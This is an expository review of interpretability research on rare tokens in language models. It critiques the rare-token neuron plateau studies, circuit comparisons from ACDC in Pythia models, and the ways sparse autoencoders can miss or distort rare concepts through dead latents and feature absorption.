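In *Emergent Specialization*, α was 1.57–4.30 for groups of rare-token neurons and 6.37–9.33 for random groups. This is the largest and most consistent difference in the three papers. But only three of the ten rare-token groups had an α below 2, and all three were groups of suppressing neurons in GPT-2 models.

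A few neurons with unusually large weights could also produce a heavy tail, even if the neurons were unrelated. If the weight vectors in a group are at right angles to each other, the eigenvalues are the squared lengths of the vectors divided by d, so a few very long vectors would be enough. Long output vectors are one of the two properties that Stolfo and colleagues used to find entropy neurons. If the rare-token groups contained some entropy neurons and the calculation used output weights, α should be low whether or not any neuron specialises in rare tokens.

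Most of these comparisons also use random neurons as controls, most of which have little influence on anything. The neurons with the most influence on common tokens would be a more informative control. If they also had low effective dimensionality and heavy-tailed weights, both properties would be signs of influence in general rather than specialisation to rare tokens.

### Clustering and attention

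Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model handles rare tokens with a separate module or with neurons from its general machinery. They treated the plateau neurons as points in a network, connected more strongly when their activations were more closely related. They used an algorithm to divide the network into communities and calculated its modularity, Q, which is the share of connection strength within communities minus the share expected by chance.

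The results differ between papers. In *Distributed Specialization*, Q was higher for plateau neurons (0.27–0.39) than for random ones (0.15–0.19) in all five models, but the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B. The paper calls this pattern inconsistent and concludes that the neurons are not clustered, which is surprising because all five differences are in the same direction. Its text also attributes two of the results to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, but its table lists the same numbers for the 1B and 1.4B models.

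In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Q was 0.03–0.11 for plateau neurons and 0.04–0.09 for random ones, with no significant difference, which supports the conclusion better. The papers may differ because the first measured connections by mutual information, while the second used correlation and ignored weak connections. The plateau also had fewer neurons in the second paper. A later conference abstract by Liu and colleagues combines the findings, but gives figures close to the second paper's and omits the higher ones from the first.

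Even a Q of zero would not rule out a dedicated module, because the network contains only plateau neurons. If they all belonged to one module and were always active together, there would be no separate communities to find, and Q would be zero. The test shows whether the plateau neurons divide into subgroups. Testing whether they form a module separate from the rest of the layer would require including other neurons in the network.

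The papers also describe the neurons as "spatially distributed", but neurons in an MLP layer have no positions. Renumbering them, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged.

Finally, Liu tested whether particular attention heads send information about rare tokens to the plateau neurons. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were similar, with a correlation of 0.89. In GPT-2 XL, removing the most important single head lowered the plateau neurons' activation by 8.2%, compared with 7.4% for a random head and 45.3% for all heads. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 7.8%, 7.1% and 42.1%.

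This is reasonable evidence against a dedicated pathway, but it doesn't favour rare-token specialists over confidence neurons. A neuron that adjusts the model's confidence in general would also need input from many heads. A simpler reason not to expect special routing when the model is predicting a rare token is that attention can't respond directly to a token the model hasn't read yet.

### What the influence ranking selects

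All three papers selected neurons by their influence on predicting rare tokens, not by whether they fire on those tokens. As in the zirconium example, a neuron that influences the prediction has to act before the rare token appears. Its activation might depend on the topic, the grammar or how uncertain the model is. The results don't show that the neurons respond to anything rare.

Liu writes that plateau neurons are "largely inactive during common token processing", but reports no activations on common tokens. Low influence under mean ablation is not evidence of inactivity. If a neuron's activation is always 5, mean ablation replaces it with 5, so the neuron has no measured influence even though it is active.

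A large influence on rare tokens also doesn't mean that a neuron affects common tokens less, as neuron E in the ablation example showed. *Emergent Specialization* reports no results for common tokens. The other two papers compare the shapes of the influence curves for rare and common tokens, but the curves don't show which neuron is at each point. None of the three papers reports how many of the neurons that most influence rare tokens are also among those that most influence common tokens, or how many are entropy or token-frequency neurons.

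An easy check would be to compare the top 64 neurons for rare tokens with the top 64 for common tokens. In GPT-2 XL, two random lists of 64 neurons would share fewer than one neuron on average. If these two lists shared 50, it would be hard to call them rare-token neurons without further evidence.

### How a confidence neuron can look specialised

A neuron that changes the model's confidence in the same way on every input can have a much larger influence on rare tokens. The simplest case is a choice between two tokens. If the correct token has probability p, its logit exceeds the other token's by

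m = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Shrinking both logits by 10%, as in the LayerNorm example, multiplies m by 0.9.

| Probability of the correct token | m | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.105 | 0.130 | +0.024 |
| 2% | −3.89 | 3.912 | 3.532 | −0.380 |

The neuron does the same thing in both cases, but the absolute change in loss is 16 times as large in the second. In that case, the loss falls because the model was confidently wrong and became less confident.

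Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 2% for 60% of rare tokens and 20% of common tokens, and a probability of 90% for the rest. The neuron's average absolute influence is then 0.24 on rare tokens and 0.10 on common ones. It appears to be 2.4 times as important for rare tokens, even though it does not distinguish between rare and common tokens.

The explanation depends on models' tendency to give rare tokens lower probabilities. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, is less confident on rarer tokens. Its average confidence was 0.675 for tokens in the rarest group and 0.883 for those in the most common one. GPT-2 and Pythia write from left to right, so these exact figures don't apply to them.

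The two-token example also overstates the effect in some cases. With only two tokens, a 2% probability for the correct one means the model gives the other 98%. If 50 tokens have a probability of 2% each, their logits are equal, and shrinking them doesn't change the probabilities. A confidence neuron should therefore have the most influence on confident mistakes. If rare tokens mostly occur where the model spreads probability across many tokens, this explanation is weaker than the example suggests.

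Some independent evidence suggests that the last layer matters most when predictions are difficult. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small on 512,000 tokens from Wikipedia, using agreement among seven neurons as a sign of how ordinary the context was. On average, the layer raised the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 where none of the seven fired and lowered it by 0.020 where all of them did.

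Balogh also identified 20 neurons that tend to fire when the model seems uncertain about the next token. They include at least four of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910), far more than expected by chance in a layer of 3,072 neurons. Neuron 2123 responds to word fragments and is less active on complete content words. Rare words are more often split into fragments, so someone comparing rare and common words could easily mistake this neuron for a rare-word detector.

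Removing the five of the 20 neurons that fire together most consistently raised perplexity by only 0.2% overall. It rose by 2.4% in less ordinary contexts and fell by 0.4% in ordinary ones. The confidence explanation requires this kind of uneven effect, but Balogh did not set out to test the plateau, and his results come from a single small model.

No independent group appears to have repeated the plateau experiment. The closest related test examined circuits instead of neurons. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits extracted from Pythia using rare tokens looked different from those extracted using common tokens but performed the same function.

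### Why common tokens have no plateau

Liu and colleagues' best reply to the confidence explanation is that common tokens have no plateau. They argue that if the plateau consisted of general confidence neurons, the same neurons should also stand out for common tokens. Liu reports that influence on common tokens followed a power law with κ = 1.84, with 95% of neurons within 0.1 of the line on the logarithmic scale. For rare tokens, the top 15–20 neurons were more than 0.5 above the line. *Distributed Specialization* reports the same contrast in several sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia.

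This is a real difference between rare and common tokens, and any alternative explanation has to account for it. But the 95% figure is less informative than it sounds, because the other 5% in GPT-2 XL would be 320 neurons, which could include the entire top 20.

The confidence explanation also predicts such a difference, for example between the neuron that shrinks the logits by 10% and an ordinary neuron that lowers the correct token's logit by 0.1.

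| Neuron | Absolute change in loss at 90% | Absolute change in loss at 2% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks all logits by 10% | 0.0243 | 0.380 | 15.6 |
| Lowers the correct logit by 0.1 | 0.0105 | 0.098 | 9.4 |

Both neurons have more influence when the correct token is unlikely, but the confidence neuron's influence grows by a factor 1.7 times as large. Suppose a group of confidence neurons is exactly on the power-law line for predictable tokens. On unlikely tokens, most neurons' influence would rise about ninefold, and the confidence neurons' about 16-fold. The confidence neurons would then be about 0.5 above the line on the logarithmic scale, since ln 1.7 ≈ 0.5.

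The match with Liu's figure is a coincidence, because the result depends on the invented probabilities of 90% and 2%. In real data, many common tokens are also hard to predict, which would make the gap smaller. But the calculation shows that a plateau can appear for rare tokens and not for common ones even when the same neurons act on both. The missing plateau for common tokens is therefore weaker evidence of specialisation than it first appears.

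Sample size may also contribute. Stolfo and colleagues used 100 passages of 256 tokens, and 25,088 is 98 × 256, so the sample probably consists of whole passages, including their common tokens. If the percentiles refer to the vocabulary, Zipf's law implies that the rarest half would supply only about 1,500 of these tokens and the rarest 15% about 360, leaving about 24,700 common ones. The average influence on rare tokens would then be much noisier than on common tokens, and a few large changes in loss could push a neuron to the top of the ranking. If the percentiles refer to the text instead, the samples would be more balanced. Calculating the ranking separately on two halves of the rare tokens would show how stable it is.

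### An experiment that could decide

A researcher could separate rarity from predictability by sorting tokens into four groups: rare and predictable, rare and unpredictable, common and predictable, and common and unpredictable. "Zirconium" after "The element with atomic number 40 is" might belong to the first group, and a common word in a surprising place might belong to the last. The table shows how two invented neurons would change the loss in the two-token case. The confidence neuron always shrinks the logits by 10%, while the specialist changes the correct token's logit by 0.5 only when that token is rare.

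| Token to predict | Probability | Confidence neuron (absolute change) | Specialist (absolute change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 90% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Rare | 2% | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Common | 90% | 0.02 | 0 |
| Common | 2% | 0.38 | 0 |

Comparing rare and common tokens that have the same probability distinguishes the two neurons. With real vocabularies, the researcher should also match tokens on the entropy of the predictions, so that confident mistakes are compared with other confident mistakes. The probabilities and entropies should come from the model before ablation. If the plateau disappears after matching, predictability probably caused it. If the same neurons still influence rare tokens much more, the evidence that they are specialists is stronger, although they should also pass the test on new tokens and against matched control neurons.

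The researcher could then use Stolfo and colleagues' methods to study how the neurons work, by repeating each ablation with LayerNorm's divisor fixed. If this removed the plateau, the neurons would be changing the model's confidence, as entropy neurons do. In Pythia, LayerNorm explains less than half of the entropy neurons' effect, so even if the plateau remained, the neurons could still be regulating confidence in another way.

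The researcher would also need to repeat the ablation while holding the logits fixed along the frequency vector v, because token-frequency neurons could pass the matched comparison. Suppose such a neuron adds −0.1 × v to the logits, the correct token has a probability of 2%, and the only competing token is 1,000 times as frequent. The neuron would lower the loss by 0.67, but it would have no effect if the two tokens were equally frequent. It therefore treats rare tokens differently, and not only because of their low probability. But it adjusts every token according to frequency, so it would be making a general frequency correction rather than encoding information about any particular rare word.

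## Different circuits for rare and common words that do the same work

A model might process rare and common words along different routes through its layers, even if no single neuron looks specialised. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in five Pythia models, the routes for rare and common words looked different but did nearly the same work. They call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

### Circuits and ACDC

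Researchers describe a route by treating a transformer as a set of components, usually attention heads and whole MLP layers, joined by connections. Every component adds its output to a shared vector that later components take as input, so a component can receive a signal from almost any earlier one. Each of these signals counts as one connection, and Pythia-410M has 80,581 connections. A circuit is a subset of the components and connections that reproduces most of the model's performance on one task.

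*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that finds a circuit by elimination. It needs pairs of prompts, one normal and one corrupted to remove the information the task requires. ACDC works backwards from the model's output, replacing the normal signal at each connection with the signal from the corrupted prompt (resample ablation). If the predictions hardly change, it removes the connection permanently.

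The usual measure of change is the KL divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the full model's probability for token i and q_i is the reduced model's. ACDC removes connection e from the current circuit C if

KL(p_full ‖ p_(C without e)) − KL(p_full ‖ p_C) < τ

for a small threshold τ. Bayat Makou and colleagues print this rule without the second term, but their finished circuits have divergences of 0.21 to 0.71, over 100 times the thresholds they used. The algorithm must therefore have compared increases.

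This rule can produce different circuits from the same mechanism, as an invented example shows. Suppose the full model gives the correct word a probability of 90% and one other word 10%, τ is 0.00063, and two connections each contribute one percentage point. Removing the first connection lowers the probability to 89% and raises the divergence by 0.0005, so ACDC discards it. Then removing the second as well would lower the probability to 88% and raise the divergence by another 0.0015, so ACDC keeps it.

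On another set of prompts, the first connection might contribute 1.2 points instead of one. Removing it would raise the divergence by 0.0007, so ACDC would keep it and discard the second connection instead. The two circuits would then share neither connection, even though both connections help on both sets of prompts.

ACDC has a reasonable record on tasks that people had already analysed by hand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, credits it with rediscovering complete circuits for tasks such as naming the person who receives something. The paper that introduced ACDC makes the slightly weaker claim that it recovers most of such a circuit. Neither claim rules out other circuits that would also work.

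### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a task that stays the same however rare the words are. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target. Here is an invented prompt (in the study, all the words in a prompt had similar frequencies):

copper tunnel velvet anchor meadow lantern basket pepper whistle marble harbor ladder bishop candle forest engine copper tunnel velvet anchor meadow

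The correct next word is "lantern", because it followed the same five words earlier. The corrupted version keeps the first 16 words but replaces the final five with new ones, such as "saddle ribbon cradle timber orbit". "Lantern" is still in the prompt, but nothing now indicates that it should come next.

They counted word frequencies in the Pile and divided the words into bands that each cover a 3.5-fold range of frequency. To control for confounds, they kept only whole lowercase words and gave every band the same mix of lengths. This left 703 words in each of four bands. The rarest band covers about 1.3 to 4.5 occurrences per million tokens, and the most common covers 54 to 186. A fifth condition, the control, mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

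These words are rare only in relative terms. The Pile has about 300 billion tokens, so even the least frequent of them occurred roughly 390,000 times in training.

For each condition, they drew three separate sets of words and prompts and ran ACDC on each set. Across five models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits. They chose the threshold τ for each model using only the control condition, so that it was not tuned to any frequency band.

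The four larger models copied words with at least 92.9% accuracy in every frequency band. Only Pythia-70M did much worse on rarer words, with 30% accuracy in the lowest band and 67% in the highest. If the larger models use different circuits for rare and common words, it is therefore unlikely to be because they fail at the task on rare words.

### Signs of specialisation

In the four larger models, each circuit alone kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in its own band. When the researchers removed a circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to one correct prompt in 225 for the other six.

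Circuits from different bands also looked different. The table gives the average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | Two draws from the same band | Two different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
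| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In every model, the confidence interval for the difference between the two columns excluded zero. If you compared one rare-word circuit with one common-word circuit in Pythia-1.4B, they would share only about a third of their connections, which might seem like good evidence for separate mechanisms.

Circuits for rarer words were also larger in the four bigger models. In Pythia-410M, ACDC kept 4.9% of connections for the lowest-frequency band and 4.1% for the highest. In Pythia-1.4B, it kept 3.2% and 2.5%. However, the differences in size between bands were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

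### Repeating and exchanging the circuits

The first column of the table weakens the case for separate mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same band overlapped by 0.385, barely more than circuits for different bands. Only 21–27% of a band's connections appeared in the circuits from all three of its draws. Most of the apparent difference between circuits for rare and common words therefore also appears when only the sample changes. Yet a circuit from one draw worked about as well on another draw's prompts as on its own, with accuracy ratios of 0.990 to 1.017 across the models.

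Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections that distinguish a band's circuit help mainly with that band. They started from a core of connections found in all five conditions, added connections from one band's circuit and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. They defined transfer efficiency as the average gain on other bands divided by the gain on the circuit's own band. A value near 1 means the added connections help the other bands about as much as their own, on average.

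| Model | Accuracy of the core | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) | Transfer efficiency | Accuracy of the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 29.5% | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% | 41.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 61.8% | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 51.4% | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 41.7% | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% | 93.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12.4% | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% | 87.9% |

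The same number of random connections added only one to three points. The selected connections were therefore useful, but almost as useful for other bands as for their own.

The researchers seem to have added everything in the circuit outside the core, including connections that other bands' circuits also contained, although the paper describes the added connections as those found in only one condition. The evidence is that in every model, the core's accuracy plus the gain from the added connections on their own band equals the accuracy of the whole circuit, to within rounding. This makes the high transfer less surprising. It still shows that a whole circuit does nearly as well on other bands as on its own, but it is weak evidence about the connections unique to one band.

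In a second test, the researchers kept connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, rather than only those that appeared in all five. In the models above 70M, this larger shared core closed at least 99% of the gap between the stricter core and the whole circuit, leaving almost nothing for unique connections to contribute. The unique connections were also unstable, with 87–93% of them appearing in only one of three draws.

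The test can't rule out a milder preference, though. The control prompts contain mostly common words, so a connection found only for the control and the two bands of more common words would still count as shared.

Many components in the stricter core are attention heads of two kinds that work together to copy sequences, which suggests how the models do the task. A previous-token head records at each position which word came before it, so the position of "lantern" would record that "meadow" came before. When "meadow" appears again, an induction head finds the position with that record and copies "lantern" from it. This procedure doesn't depend on how often either word occurred in training, so a model has no obvious need for a separate version for rare words.

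Bayat Makou and colleagues also repeated the comparison with EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate the importance of connections. Its circuits were much less accurate than ACDC's at the same size, and overlapped with them by only 0.28 to 0.60. But across ten sizes, no model's circuits did more than 4.6 percentage points better on their own band, and some did worse. The lack of a large advantage is therefore not specific to ACDC.

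### A small advantage that remained

The gains in the table are still 1.6 to 2.9 points larger on a circuit's own band, a statistically significant difference in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to resample ablation, because it wasn't significant with zero or mean ablation.

This explanation is less secure than they suggest, because a small own-band preference could be real. The three largest models hardly worked under zero ablation, and the added connections gained less than half a point on any band, so there was almost no advantage left to detect. Under mean ablation, the own-band advantage in those models was larger, at roughly five to seven points, but it varied too much to be significant.

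Averaging over all the bands may also hide an effect specific to rare words, but the researchers' accuracy figures for Pythia-1.4B allow a more direct comparison. Where the circuits and the prompts come from the same pair of bands, the table gives the average of the two circuits' accuracies, each measured on the circuit's own band.

| Circuits taken from | Accuracy on the two rarer bands | Accuracy on the two commoner bands |
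|---|---|---|
| The two rarer bands | 83% | 92% |
| The two commoner bands | 72% | 91% |

Rare-word circuits handled common words as well as common-word circuits did, but common-word circuits lost about 11 points on rare words. The equivalent loss was four to nine points in the 160M, 410M and 1B models. This asymmetry is the study's best evidence that rare words need something that common words don't.

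Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the pattern to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the common-word circuits. If so, the network may process rare words with more of the same components rather than different ones. Pruning both kinds of circuit to the same number of connections would help test this.

### Swapping internal vectors

Another test used the full models instead of the circuits. The researchers took the vector at the last position of a prompt from one band and inserted it at the same place in a prompt from another band. If the model then produced the first prompt's target, its later layers could use the vector regardless of its band. In models with at least 160M parameters, these swaps succeeded in at least 94% of cases for every pair of bands. Their success rates differed from those of swaps within a band by an average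 of at most 0.4 points.

The choice of layer makes this weak evidence that the models represent rare and common words interchangeably, though Bayat Makou and colleagues treat it as causal evidence. They made the swap at the layer where it worked best, which in the 70M, 160M and 410M models was the last layer. That layer's output at that position determines the next-word prediction, so replacing the whole vector there also replaces the prediction, however the model arrived at it.

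In the 1B and 1.4B models, two layers remained after the swap. The result shows that those two layers can complete the task for both rare and common words, but leaves open the main question of whether the earlier layers determined the answer in the same way for both.

### How source-level evaluation inflates accuracy

The accuracy figures above come from edge-level evaluation, which preserves only the connections (edges) the algorithm selected. Many earlier studies used source-level evaluation, which preserves all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contains at least one of them.

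Suppose an attention head sends signals to 100 later components, and a circuit includes three of those connections. Edge-level evaluation preserves the three and replaces the other 97 signals with corrupted ones. Source-level evaluation preserves all 100, so the model can still use the 97 connections outside the circuit.

In Pythia-1.4B, the core found in all five conditions had 12% accuracy at edge level but about 97% at source level, an inflation of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the inflation was 22 points. Most of the source-level accuracy in Pythia-1.4B came from connections outside the core, so a researcher using only that figure would wrongly conclude that the core was almost a complete circuit.

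This also matters for transfer tests, because a rare-word circuit that works on common words at source level may do so through connections outside the circuit. The test could then miss real specialisation as easily as unimportant differences.

### Two rules that do use different circuits

The method might have found no specialisation here because it cannot detect it. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow two different rules, with the first token of each prompt indicating which rule to use. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table of token pairs memorised in training. Two prompts that differed only in the first token could therefore have different correct answers.

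Seven models learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy. Before running ACDC, the researchers used ablation to check whether the rules used different components. In six models, removing the attention heads from the last three of the four layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while removing the MLP layers there damaged the memorised answers but not copying. The rest of the experiment used these six models.

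| Measure | Same rule, different draws | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 0.14 by chance. Transfer efficiency was at least 0.81 between frequency bands but −0.06 between the rules, so the connections that distinguished one rule's circuit did not help with the other rule.

The method can therefore detect a clear division of labour. But this was an easy case, because one rule depended on attention and the other on MLP layers, and the researchers excluded the model where that division was less clear. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect a partial division, such as a shared copying mechanism with a few additional connections for rare words.

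### Subject–verb agreement

The researchers then tried a task that requires some knowledge of the words. After "The curtains near the scaffold", the model should predict "are" rather than "is", because the subject is plural even though the nearer noun is singular. The corrupted version begins "The curtain". Only the frequency of the nouns varied, and the main comparison used three frequency bands, each with 117 length-matched pairs of singular and plural nouns.

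Transfer efficiency between these bands was 94–99%. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits did slightly better on their own band in every model, but the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests only in Pythia-410M, where it was 1.9 points.

The copying task showed signs that rare words need more components, but this task did not. Circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits for the most frequent of the three bands transferred better to rarer nouns than the reverse. The pattern in the copying task may therefore depend on something about copying rather than on rarity in general. When copying, the model must also output the rare word itself, whereas here the answer is always "is" or "are".

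The replication covered only the overlap and transfer tests, with no swapped vectors and no source-level comparison.

### Effects the study could have missed

The copying experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It could easily have missed smaller advantages.

The study also provides little evidence about very rare words. The next band down, at roughly 0.4 to 1.3 occurrences per million, had only 97 lowercase words, too few to match for length, so Bayat Makou and colleagues analysed it separately without that control. In the three largest models, circuits for this band again transferred better to the other bands than the other bands' circuits did to it. Even these words occurred over 100,000 times in training, so the study would not have found a mechanism for words seen a few hundred times.

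ACDC also keeps or removes each connection for the whole prompt at once. If rare and common words used the same connection at different positions, their circuits would look the same. A follow-up analysis found small differences of this kind, but the researchers did not extract separate circuits for each position.

### What circuits can say about neurons

The smallest parts in these circuits are attention heads and whole MLP layers. ACDC can keep or remove a connection from an MLP layer, but it can't separate the neurons inside, and neither task tested for features inside a component. If one neuron in a layer mattered only for rare words and another only for common words, the layer could belong to both circuits with identical connections. The study therefore can't refute a claim that a particular neuron is specialised to rare or common words.

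Copying is also a poor test of whether a model has neurons that store knowledge about rare words. A model can copy "zirconium" without having stored any facts about it. A neuron might be irrelevant to copying "zirconium" but essential for predicting it after "The element with atomic number 40 is".

On average, 62–68% of neurons in the models' MLP layers differed between word-frequency bands in their value before the non-linear function, using a test that would flag 1% by chance. These neurons aren't necessarily specialists, because with enough prompts even a tiny difference can be significant. A search based on activations could therefore easily produce a long list of "frequency neurons", even though these models' circuits for rare and common words were largely interchangeable.

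Predictions for rarer words also settled later in all five models, by about seven layers in the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B. The researchers measured this by converting the vector after each layer into predictions, as if the model ended there. Late MLP layers contributed slightly more for rarer words too. A neuron in the last MLP layer could therefore have more influence on rare words partly because their predictions have not yet settled. This is another possible explanation for the rare-token plateau, which Liu and colleagues found in the last layer. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite that work in support of their own conclusion, but it lacked the exchange between conditions that makes Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuit study informative.

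Comparing the top 64 neurons for rare tokens with the top 64 for common ones also requires knowing how much the selection varies between samples. Repeating the selection on fresh samples of rare words shows how much two lists overlap when both come from rare words. Suppose the rare and common lists share 28 neurons, and two lists made from different rare words share 30. Almost all of the apparent separation between rare and common would then come from the instability of the selection.

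## Finding rare concepts with sparse autoencoders

Each MLP layer was a single part of the Pythia circuits, so they couldn't show whether anything inside a layer specialises in rare words. Testing a layer's neurons one at a time could also miss this specialisation, because superposition may lead a network to represent "zirconium" as a pattern across hundreds of neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. Each neuron would then have low precision for zirconium, even if the whole pattern identified it perfectly.

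A latent can detect such a pattern because it takes a weighted sum of all the entries in a layer's vector. But researchers have to train the autoencoder that defines the latent, and their choices affect which concepts get latents. A search for rare concepts can therefore find nothing, or find an apparent specialist, for reasons that have little to do with the model under study.

### Competition for latents

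Training minimises an autoencoder's average reconstruction error, so a latent is more valuable if it helps on many inputs. Suppose a latent for a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would reduce the error by 1 each time. This would lower the average error by 0.00001. Using the same latent to distinguish two varieties of a concept that occurs once in 100 tokens might reduce the error by only 0.01 each time, but it would lower the average by 0.0001, ten times as much. An autoencoder with few latents should therefore split the common concept before it represents the rare one.

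The number of latents that can fire at once is also limited. If 64 of 16,384 latents fire on each token, the average latent fires on one token in 256. A latent reserved for the rare concept would fire about 390 times less often.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) compared autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, by checking which concepts, such as particular chemical elements, had their own latent. A concept had a 50% chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents that ever fired. Only about 12 million latents fired in the largest autoencoder, so the frequency for a 50% chance was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

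This relationship comes from one model and may not hold exactly elsewhere. If it did hold, an autoencoder with 16,384 working latents would probably have no latent for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens, even if the model represents that concept well.

### Dead and almost-dead latents

A latent that never fires is dead and reduces the dictionary's effective size. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares autoencoders trained with the same settings on many models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules.

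They traced much of the difference to entries of the activation vector with large, nearly constant values. In their example, one entry is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent whose starting weight on the large entry is 0.01 receives +10 from it on every input, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 receives −10. The other entries are too small to change this much, so the first latent is always positive and the second never is.

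More generally, a latent's value before ReLU is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where w contains the latent's weights, x is the activation vector and μ is its mean over all inputs. The first term is constant, and only the second depends on the input. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem as γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They estimate the share of latents that start out unable to exceed zero on any of 100,000 inputs as

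Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 0.001% when γ is 1, 30% when it is 8 and 39% when it is 15. In TopK autoencoders, further latents die because they are positive but never among the K largest. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that died from negative values and 0.89 with the share that died from this competition.

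Training can revive dead latents, but slowly. A latent that never fires receives no gradient, so one whose value is always negative can revive only after the autoencoder learns μ and subtracts it from the input. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million training steps. Subtracting the mean from the start avoids this delay. In the protein model ESM3, it reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero.

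It also increased the number of known biological concepts, out of 187, that at least one latent detected with an F1 above 0.7.

| Latents in the dictionary | Concepts found, ordinary start | Concepts found, mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Subtracting the mean added 39 concepts to the smallest dictionary, while quadrupling the dictionary's size added only 12. These results show that an autoencoder can miss a concept that the model represents well enough for another autoencoder to find, although the counts aren't broken down by rarity.

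Subtracting the mean doesn't always prevent dead latents. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance, and about 58% of latents were still dead after training. But Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without dead latents on all the language models they tried, so these outliers are more likely to explain missing concepts in protein and vision models than in language models.

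A dead latent of this kind never learned to detect a concept because its random starting weights prevented it. A latent that fires very rarely is more ambiguous. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) call a latent almost dead if it fires on fewer than one token in 100,000. A perfect detector for a rarer concept would also meet this definition.

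Researchers trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, with 128 latents active per token. When they then allowed only 64 or 32 to be active, the number of almost-dead latents rose, as expected if some latents fire only weakly. A latent that ranks 50th in activation strength on the few inputs it responds to is active when the limit is 128, but silent when the limit is 32. Lowering the limit to get a shorter list of active latents may therefore silence some that detect rare concepts.

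Balagansky and colleagues reduced this problem by changing the training objective. They trained their autoencoder to minimise the average error when reconstructing each input from its strongest latent, its two strongest, and so on up to 128. It had about as many almost-dead latents as the other autoencoders when up to 128 latents could be active, but fewer than the others when they lowered that limit.

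### Absorption

Even a latent that fires often may not detect everything it appears to detect. Suppose a model represents "iron" by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for chemical elements and one for iron specifically. An autoencoder could use a latent for each direction, and both would have an activation of 1 on "iron". If training penalises the sum of the activations, the penalty is 2.

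The iron latent could instead represent both directions at once. Its output vector would point halfway between them, and an activation of √2, or 1.41, would reproduce "iron" exactly. The general latent could then fire only on other elements. The reconstruction would be just as good, and the penalty would be lower. In a TopK autoencoder, which has no such penalty, this would free a place for another latent. This is called feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the inputs that a more general one should cover.

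*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports examples in autoencoders trained on real language models. One latent seemed to detect tokens that begin with S, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent for "short" fired instead, and its output vector also carried information about the first letter.

Absorption could make a general latent look specialised to rare inputs. Suppose a text mentions chemical elements 1,000 times, and 900 of those mentions are of ten common elements. If a latent fires on every mention, 10% of its firings are on rare elements, so its precision for them is 10%. If each common element also has its own latent, and those latents absorb the 900 common mentions, the general latent fires only on the other 100 and its precision rises to 100%. Common concepts are more likely to have their own latents, so absorption probably tends to leave general latents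 with the rarer cases.

The model in this example treats rare and common elements alike. A researcher could discover this by taking the model's vector on "iron", where the general latent is inactive, and measuring how far it points along that latent's output direction. A large value would show that the general information is still present. Ablating the latent wouldn't reveal the problem, because its activation on "iron" is already zero.

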